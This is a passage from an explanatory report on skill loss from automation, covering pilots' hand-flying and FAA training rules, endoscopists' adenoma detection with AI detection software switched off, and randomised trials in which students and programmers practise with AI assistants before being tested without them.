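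Practising hand-flying on passenger flights carries a risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to hand-fly the approach to East Midlands airport in England because the weather was fairly good. They forgot to select a mode on the flight computer, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed that they were too high, they switched the flight director off. They had enough distance left to recover, but the pilot could not steady the aircraft and let the speed drop too far. The aircraft landed hard with its nose high, and the tail struck the runway. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

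The landing would probably have been uneventful if the pilot had not tried to fly by hand, but the pilot's hand-flying would have been just as weak on a day when the autopilot failed. Many pilots told Ebbatson they were in a "catch 22". If they switched the automation off, they risked straying outside the limits and increasing their workload, but if they left it on, their skills would decay.

Pilots can practise in simulators without putting passengers at risk, and Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain the thinking skills that had declined most in their tests. They also suggest that pilots could follow what the automation is doing more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

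### What the rules require

Older US rules limit how long a pilot may go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, these limits reflect research on forgetting. A pilot can stay away for almost two years and still fly alone under visual rules, but only six months under instrument rules, which demand more thought. Such limits do little to preserve airline pilots' hand-flying skills. The 16 pilots in Casner's study had averaged 623 hours in the previous year, but automation had done much of the flying.

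In 2013 the FAA published rules that required airlines to improve their training in manual flying and in monitoring, with a deadline of 2019. The binding US rules now require crews to practise these manoeuvres by hand:

- slow flight, stalls and recovery from upsets, in which the aircraft has departed from its normal attitude
- flight without reliable speed readings, as on Air France 447
- take-off and departure, and descent, approach and landing
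- an engine failure at take-off and an instrument approach with an engine out
- recovery from a bounced landing

The inspector general examined the FAA's oversight while airlines were still preparing for the deadline. Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016) reports that the auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines. According to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016), they concluded that the FAA had no process for assessing whether pilots kept up their manual flying or monitored automated systems adequately. 50SKYSHADES's *FAA failing to ensure airline pilots retain flying skills, report shows* adds that the FAA had advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to practise, but had not checked whether pilots were spending more time flying by hand. The inspector general made two recommendations, one on monitoring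 and one on manual flying, according to AIN.

The FAA's fullest guidance came six years later in *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular, which has no legal force. Its premise is that every pilot must be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, for a whole flight if necessary. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly at least some complete departures and arrivals, using different combinations of the automatic systems. The captain should decide when this is appropriate, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, and the crew's fatigue and experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night, and against quotas of hand-flying hours unless scientific evidence supports them.

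Several parts of the circular match the simulator studies' findings. The FAA asks airlines to ensure that pilots on long flights with relief crews regularly get hands-on time at the controls, which addresses the problem Haslbeck measured. It links hand-flying errors in accidents and incidents to weak cognitive skills, as Casner's results would suggest. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard test exercises by heart, including the single-engine approach Ebbatson used, so these may not reveal their real skill. It suggests a surprise exercise instead, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

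In Europe, the one-dot limit set a standard for the day of the check but did not itself require pilots to practise between checks. The United States presented its draft circular to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*. The presentation did not bind other governments to the American approach. In January 2026 the FAA still listed the circular as active.

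### Have the rules restored skill?

The simulator studies cannot show whether the rules have helped, because Ebbatson, Casner and Haslbeck all tested their pilots before the 2019 deadline. But Haslbeck's results provide a baseline. If the same airline put a new random sample of pilots through the same approach, researchers could see whether fewer of them strayed beyond one dot. They would also need to know how much each pilot had flown by hand, since the rules can only help if practice has increased.

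The studies also don't show how much practice is enough, so an airline could not use them to set a sensible monthly minimum. Haslbeck's short-haul pilots, who landed about 16 times a month, flew more accurately than colleagues who landed two or three times, but none of these experiments assigned pilots to different amounts of practice.

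## Colonoscopy: doctors' detection rates with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor looks for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can become cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera picture during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one.

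The standard measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later bowel cancers. The rate is a less direct measure of skill than the one-dot limit for pilots because it also depends on the patients, and men and older people have more adenomas.

With AI, the rate rose by 8.1 percentage points on average across 20 randomised trials. No randomised trial has yet shown that the extra detections reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it, as *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, points out. These trials compared doctors with and without the software. They did not ask whether the same doctors became worse without it, a loss that 77% of physicians in a US survey feared, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

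### The Polish study

The first direct evidence came from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres installed an Olympus detection system as part of a trial of AI in cancer screening. The equipment then switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date. The doctors therefore still did some examinations without AI, which the researchers could compare with those from before the installation.

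The study compared roughly three months before the AI was installed with three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days with the AI off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined (95% confidence interval: 16 to 105 fewer).

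| Per 1,000 examinations without AI | Before AI | After AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 284 | 224 | 0.0089 |
| Adenomas found | 540 | 430 | 0.071 |
| Advanced adenomas found | 62 | 63 | 0.92 |
| Examinations that found a cancer | 8 | 12 | 0.35 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. The total number of adenomas also fell by about a fifth, but this narrowly missed significance, so it is weak evidence that nothing changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the large or more abnormal ones most likely to become cancer, did not fall. But they are rare, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of nearly half. The extra misses were probably mostly small adenomas, which makes the harm to patients hard to judge.

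In the same months, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 AI-assisted examinations (25.3%), a higher rate than without the AI but no better than their unassisted rate in the autumn. Someone who looked only at the later months would have concluded that the AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, if using it had already made the doctors in the trials' comparison groups worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, answers that nobody can support this without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

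### What else could explain the fall

The patients examined after the AI arrived were more often men (45.4%, up from 38.0%) and younger (median age 59, down from 62). More men should raise the detection rate, and younger patients should lower it. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the effect of AI exposure, holding the patients' sex, age group and alarm symptoms constant and allowing for differences between doctors. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Without the adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.70, so these differences between patients do not explain the fall.

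The regression cannot correct for unrecorded differences. The reason for the examination was missing from the records in 537 of the 1,443 unassisted cases. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed places for people on the waiting list. These people may have differed from the autumn's patients in other ways.

The suspension also made the centres busier, with 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors on a heavier schedule may have had less time or been more tired. The regression did not include workload, so the odds ratio of 0.69 does not rule out this explanation. The better result on AI days doesn't rule it out either, since tired doctors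 with a helpful machine would produce the same three detection rates as deskilled doctors with one.

The Polish researchers had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important omission. Withdrawal time is how long the doctor takes to bring the camera out. Most of the searching happens then, so a doctor who hurries is likely to miss more. These times would have helped to interpret the detection rates, but the researchers would still have had to work out whether any hurrying was because patients were waiting or because doctors had come to rely on the AI.

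A comparison group without AI would have been more useful still. The study randomised whether the AI was on for a given date, but all 19 doctors were exposed to it. Results from similar centres that went without AI that winter would have shown whether detection rates were falling anyway. No statistical adjustment can replace that comparison. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later AI-off patients were randomly allocated.

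Budzyń and colleagues chose a short window so that slow changes over the years would not distort the comparison, but Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The research on skill decay supports him. Tatel's three-month estimates are for people who have stopped using a skill, whereas these doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. They are more likely to have changed their habits than to have forgotten how to see a polyp. That is no better for the patient, but a habit should be quicker to correct than a lost skill.

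Some of the fall may also be due to chance. The rate dropped at all four centres, but the largest drop, 12.1 points, was at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%. An unusually high rate tends to come down at the next measurement whatever happens in between. Most of the doctors' rates fell and only four improved, but the individual figures are not very reliable because each doctor did only about 40 examinations before and 35 after.

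Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this type of evidence as a signal that can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it. That seems right, because although the adjusted result makes it unlikely that a change in the patients' age and sex was responsible, heavier workload remains a serious alternative explanation to AI.

### The Norwegian trial

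*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that was planned in advance. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at a university clinic, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice did colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. They aimed for at least 100 in each of the three phases. This design allowed each doctor's later results to be compared with their own earlier ones.

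Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The AI system was GI Genius, sold by Medtronic. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it needs no laboratory result. The measure includes some polyps that are not adenomas, leaves out the smallest adenomas, and depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

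| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues expected AI to improve both groups' results, and the improvement to last after the AI was removed. Only the inexperienced doctors improved with it, and their results without it afterwards were not significantly different from their starting results. The experienced doctors found a polyp in 11 fewer patients per 1,000 after the AI was removed. That drop was much smaller than the 60 per 1,000 in Poland and could easily be due to chance. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

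The result for the inexperienced doctors is hard to interpret. Their unassisted rate seems to have risen from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the doctors with the highest rates did most of the examinations in the last phase, while three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25. The rise almost disappears once the model adjusts for who did each examination (odds ratio 1.03). Patients in the last phase were also older (a median of 61, against 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors find far fewer polyps. The model adjusts for neither difference, so the change in patients may have hidden a decline. The last phase came 17 months after the first on average. Trainees should improve in that time anyway, so the trial cannot show whether they would have improved more without AI.

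The experienced doctors are more comparable to the Polish ones. The lower end of their confidence interval, 0.76, corresponds to a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%. A decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely for these six doctors, but the trial doesn't rule out a smaller one.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to an outage, when doctors would have been relying on AI the day before, and the Norwegian trial to a permanent withdrawal. The trial did not report results for the first weeks after removal separately, and a brief dip would hardly change the average over the whole phase.

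Both results could be right for two more reasons. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, a measure that excludes polyps under 5 millimetres might not show the same loss in Norway. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it. Doctors who never came to depend on the software would lose little when it was switched off.

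### Three years in Yokohama

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies over a much longer period, from January 2021 to December 2023, at Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital in Japan. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and spread patients equally between the two kinds of room. After excluding many patients, the researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, leaving 2,356 in each group.

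The researchers grouped the doctors by whether their adenoma detection rate before the AI arrived was above or below 25%, and kept a running tally of each group's results. In examinations without AI, the doctors with higher initial rates improved faster and kept a higher rate, while the others showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that unassisted detection had not declined.

This is evidence against lasting harm from regular use, because the doctors were still working with AI in other rooms, much as the Polish doctors were on other days. But the study covered a single hospital and included no doctors who never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve or decline for other reasons over three years. Ordinary gains from practice could hide a slow loss from AI.

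What the doctors found is also in dispute. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, uses the study's supplementary figures to show that doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres and over, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter attributes this to the AI's boxes drawing doctors' attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Patients were not randomly assigned, so more of those with cancer may have happened to go to the rooms without AI, although the letter describes the groups as well matched. If the letter's explanation is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor guide to what doctors lose or gain with AI, because finding many small growths can raise it even when doctors miss the important ones. The Polish results had the opposite pattern,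 with a lower detection rate and no fall in advanced adenomas.

None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order. Such a trial would need to record withdrawal times and workload, and to follow the doctors closely in the first weeks after the AI is switched off.

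### Do doctors wait for the box?

Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI rely on it too much and become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, suggest more specifically that doctors stop searching the bowel wall systematically for polyps and wait for the software to mark them with boxes.

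The main evidence is a 2022 eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues. According to Zhou, participants' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when the detection software was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov report that participants also mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often.

The experiment fits the explanation, but it measured people's eye movements with the software on, whereas the detection rate in Poland fell with the software off. The explanation works only if people keep searching more narrowly when the software is off, which the experiment did not test. A shorter eye path may also be harmless when the software is on, because a box draws the eye straight to the polyp. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support, but the Polish doctors could see whether the AI was on.

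Interviews with doctors give the idea only partial support. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used detection software. None relied on it alone. Those early in their careers leaned on it most and often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors searched for themselves and used the software as a safety net, while most of those late in their careers found the false alarms so distracting that they stopped using it. By that pattern, the Polish doctors, who averaged 27.6 years' experience, should have been among the least likely to wait for the software to draw a box. But the Canadians could turn the software off, while in Poland the equipment turned it on according to the date. The interviews also relied on doctors' own accounts, and people don't always judge accurately where their attention goes.

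Another possible explanation is that the doctors shifted their attention to other parts of the task. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (which shares its title with the Polish study), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and put more effort into the rest. An endoscopist might take more care to expose hidden folds of the bowel or judge which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and say the Polish results show it happening. The results don't establish that, because the Polish researchers did not measure how well the doctors did anything else. Even if van de Sande and colleagues are right, the skill the doctors neglected is the one they would need when the AI is off.

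Other skills may respond differently to AI. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors got better at judging a polyp's type by eye while using AI that assesses the type. Doctors using such software can compare its judgement with their own, and laboratory results later show which was right. With detection software, they get no such feedback on polyps that both they and the software missed.

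### What the European society advises

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its advice in a position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025), *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. Yuichi Mori, who led the work, also co-authored the Polish study and the Norwegian trial. The statement is based on expert opinion because the group found too few prospective studies to grade. The group voted anonymously in February 2025, six months before the Polish results came out.

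Ninety-three percent agreed that clinicians need to be competent in standard endoscopy before they use AI. The society found too little evidence to say whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after mastering the basics. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

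The society also says that doctors should learn not to rely exclusively on AI (97% agreement), and that hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce it (92%). If the figures get worse, a hospital may consider removing the AI. The society mentions that a "washout period", a stretch of work without the software, might be needed to see how AI has affected doctors' own ability. It does not recommend that doctors practise regularly with the AI off.

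Three groups propose that doctors practise with the AI switched off, but none reports a test of whether such practice works. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule AI-off practice, either in routine work or in simulation, and to audit doctors' results with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic AI-off sessions and formal tests of competence for trainees. Barkun and colleagues suggest that doctors early in their careers practise detection with and without the software.

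The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that occasional sessions without AI would preserve doctors' skills. Its doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations with the AI off, far more than any scheduled session would provide, and their detection rates still fell. If AI caused that fall, switching it off now and then will not be enough, and doctors may also need to see their own unassisted detection rates so that they notice a decline.

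Practice without AI can also put patients at a disadvantage, as hand-flying on passenger flights can for passengers. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 76 more patients per 1,000 with the AI on, and patients examined on a practice day would lose that benefit. The AI made no significant difference for the experienced doctors, so their patients would lose little. The trainees, who most need to build the skill, would do better to start in simulation or with a supervisor watching the same screen.

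## Trials that give people AI help and then take it away

Unlike the colonoscopy studies, trials with students, programmers and online volunteers assign people at random to practise a task with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then take the assistant away and give everyone the same test.

These trials assign AI help at random, so the two groups should start out about equally able and motivated. Everyone is then tested without AI, so the scores don't include its contribution. If the groups' scores differ by more than chance would produce, and similar people dropped out of each group, practising with AI must have changed what people could do.

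The control group shows how well people do after practising unaided, not how well they did before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone scores 40% before practice, and that afterwards the control group scores 70% and the AI group 55%. The AI group learned less than the control group but still improved. Most of these trials therefore measure something closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

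### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. One group practised as usual. A second used an open chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, which would give complete answers. A third used a tutor based on the same model, which had hints designed by teachers and was instructed not to give the answer away. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three school years, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the trial. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

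| Type of help in practice | Practice score, compared with the control group | Exam score without AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative to the control group's scores, which makes the exam loss look larger than it was. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the loss to 0.19 standard deviations. They report a standard deviation of 0.277 for the control group's scores, so the loss was about 5 marks out of 100.

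Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the open chatbot as a "crutch", getting the answers without learning how to work them out. Tsipursky (2026) points out in a *Skeptic* magazine commentary, *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, that a school judging the tools by practice work alone would have concluded that both had greatly improved learning.

Students who used the guarded tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but no higher in the exam. The guardrails prevented the harm, but there is no sign that the students learned more than they would have from ordinary practice.

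### Learning a new programming tool

The same thing can happen to adults learning on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with the Trio library. Half of them could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read and find errors in code that used it. The quiz did not ask them to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want to penalise small syntax errors.

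The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). The article also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large, but the estimate is rough because each group had 26 people.

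The AI users took about 23 minutes and the others 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four people in the control group ran out of time on the second. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster and did even worse on the quiz. Many of the pilot's unaided participants had lost time on basic Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial.

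The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. Programmers need this skill when they cannot trust the AI's code. People without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library fails. This fits Bainbridge's account of how operators learn. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

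The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the gap might have closed within days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison of 55 students that included a second quiz 48 hours later. On the first quiz, students who had worked without AI scored 53% and those who had used ChatGPT scored 41%. The gap was the same two days later, because the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Twelve of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of code, compared with one of the 26 others. The unaided students had also spent nearly twice as long on one task (11.4 minutes against 5.9), so some of the difference may come from the extra time.

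### Giving up sooner

A person who has to take over from a machine must also be willing to keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured both skill and persistence in three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants did sums with fractions in two of the experiments, and in the other they answered reading practice questions for the SAT, a US college admissions test.

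Participants in the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems. Liu and colleagues had given it the correct solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12, 11 or 5 practice problems, depending on the experiment, the panel disappeared without warning, leaving three problems to do without it. The control group did the same problems without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor answering wrongly affected their pay, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

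| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without help: AI group | Solved without help: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | Effect on problems solved, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

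The largest of these gaps is the least reliable. In the original fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying answers from the AI, but the control group had no AI to copy from. As a result, the check excluded 43 of the 163 control participants and only 6 of the 191 AI users, which probably left the AI group weaker on average.

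For the improved design, the researchers gave everyone a short test before the AI appeared and used it to exclude about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a side panel of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, in case the change of screen was distracting. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

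Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle through a problem do not find out that they can solve it. A simpler possible explanation is that the control group had just worked through a series of similar problems, while many AI users had copied their answers and so had not warmed up. If so, the gap might have closed after a few more problems, but the test was too short to show this.

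Cheating could distort the results in either direction. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help, but the participants were working on their own computers. Control participants who secretly used AI would have made the loss look bigger, and people in the AI group who secretly used it during the final test would have hidden some of the loss. When Shen and Tamkin ran pilots on one online platform, 35% of participants in one pilot broke the rule against AI, as did about 25% in another, even after explicit warnings. They then moved to a different platform and checked screen recordings.

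### Asking for answers or asking for explanations

In these trials, people who used the same assistant in different ways had very different results. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Habit | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
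| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people with the last three habits scored about as well as the control group or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own habits. A programmer who asks why the code works may have been more curious or able to start with, and might have scored well without any assistant.

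Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their improved fractions experiment. About 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. Those who mainly asked for answers also scored 11 percentage points lower than on their own earlier test, while the control group stayed level. The groups had started with similar scores, so differences in ability are a less likely explanation, but motivation could still matter.

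Randomising how people use the AI would give better evidence. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to do this by varying the price of help. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20, then worked alone again. During practice, two of the three groups could buy hints with points that counted towards a bonus. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each hint revealed the correct position of one object and cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

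People with cheap hints bought about twice as many as those with expensive ones (6.7 against 3.3 on average). By the final phase, the group without hints was placing 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start. The gain was 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap ones. This order is consistent with easy help weakening learning, but the difference between the cheap-hint group and the group without hints passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had had cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who had had none.

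Wu and colleagues also measured how long each person worked on a puzzle before asking for a hint. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of hints made no difference. This could mean that people can get plenty of help without harm if they try first. But the researchers did not set how long people tried, so the link may only reflect persistence.

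Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether software could change the habit of relying on AI for answers. They were wary of assistants that refuse to give answers, because refusals can discourage weaker learners and people can get around them. Their 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full solution only on request. Between problems, the software showed some participants how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skill, and prompted them to think about how well they understood the work. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer after general guidance or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the solution.

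The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). For someone with a 50% chance of solving a test problem, that would be a rise to about 60%. The points changed neither result. People may therefore have been handing over the work because they did not realise that this hurt their learning, rather than because they lacked a reason to do it themselves. The Turkish trial gives some support for this, since according to Maier and colleagues, students with the open chatbot did not notice that they had done worse in the exam.

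Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly chose some learners to steer towards using AI for guidance, for example with a tutoring prompt, written advice or a requirement to take notes. In four, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, at the Technical University of Munich, programming students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, at the University of Nottingham, written advice made students paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not improve their exam results.

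### Trials in which people kept their gains

Other trials have found that people do better after AI help, even once it is gone. Contractor and Reyes ran one of the more careful ones in spring 2025, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about and write an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The researchers randomly assigned students to a proctored room where AI was allowed or one where it was not. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they returned for an unannounced test and another essay, again without AI.

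| Outcome without AI | Students without AI access | Gain from AI access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) | 0.021 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) | 0.068 |
| Essay a week later, out of 10 | 4.47 | +0.33 (0.24 standard deviations) | 0.083 |

The same-day gain is probably slightly overestimated, because students with AI were more likely to break the rules during that test. Excluding the rule-breakers lowers it to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody broke the rules a week later. The later gains are more uncertain, since neither quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, but they appeared on two different kinds of test. About 30% of the students who could use AI did not, so the effect on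 those who used it was larger than these averages.

The students who kept their gains were mostly those who had asked for explanations. Those who had the AI write for them handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better on the day, but a week later they wrote no better than the control group. Only about half a dozen students used the AI this way, so this is weak evidence at most.

Contractor and Reyes also gathered the results of 14 other randomised trials in which students used AI and then took a test without it. On average, the students with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval: 0.08 to 0.29). The results varied a great deal:

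| Trial | Students analysed | Effect on the test without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Dental students in Wuhan, practical skills, ChatGPT plus videos | 187 | +0.67 |
| University students in Berlin, economics, GPT-4 tutor | 334 | +0.34 |
| Secondary pupils in Sierra Leone, maths, Gemini in half of lessons for eight weeks | 1,423 | +0.26 |
| Secondary pupils in Nigeria, English, chatbot | 759 | +0.24 |
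| University students in Nottingham, Esperanto, ChatGPT | 572 | +0.04 |
| University students in Munich, programming, ChatGPT | 275 | −0.01 |
| High-school students in Turkey, maths, open chatbot | 839 | −0.19 |

In the Berlin trial, another group could use the tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone. Their gain was smaller (0.13) and not statistically significant, which is evidence against a rule that people should always work alone first. In the Nigerian trial, pupils also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their ordinary school exam. That trial took place in after-school classes with a teacher present, so some of the gain may come from the extra teaching.

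The average of 0.19 is reasonable evidence on whether students can learn with AI, but weaker evidence about adults at work. Contractor and Reyes included only trials with students, so they left out Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Liu's online volunteers. Several of the tools were also built or adapted for teaching, whereas an office worker is more likely to use an ordinary chatbot. An older experiment, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, has the same limitation. People who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those with no help. But the help was tutoring material, and participants couldn't ask ChatGPT to do the work for them.

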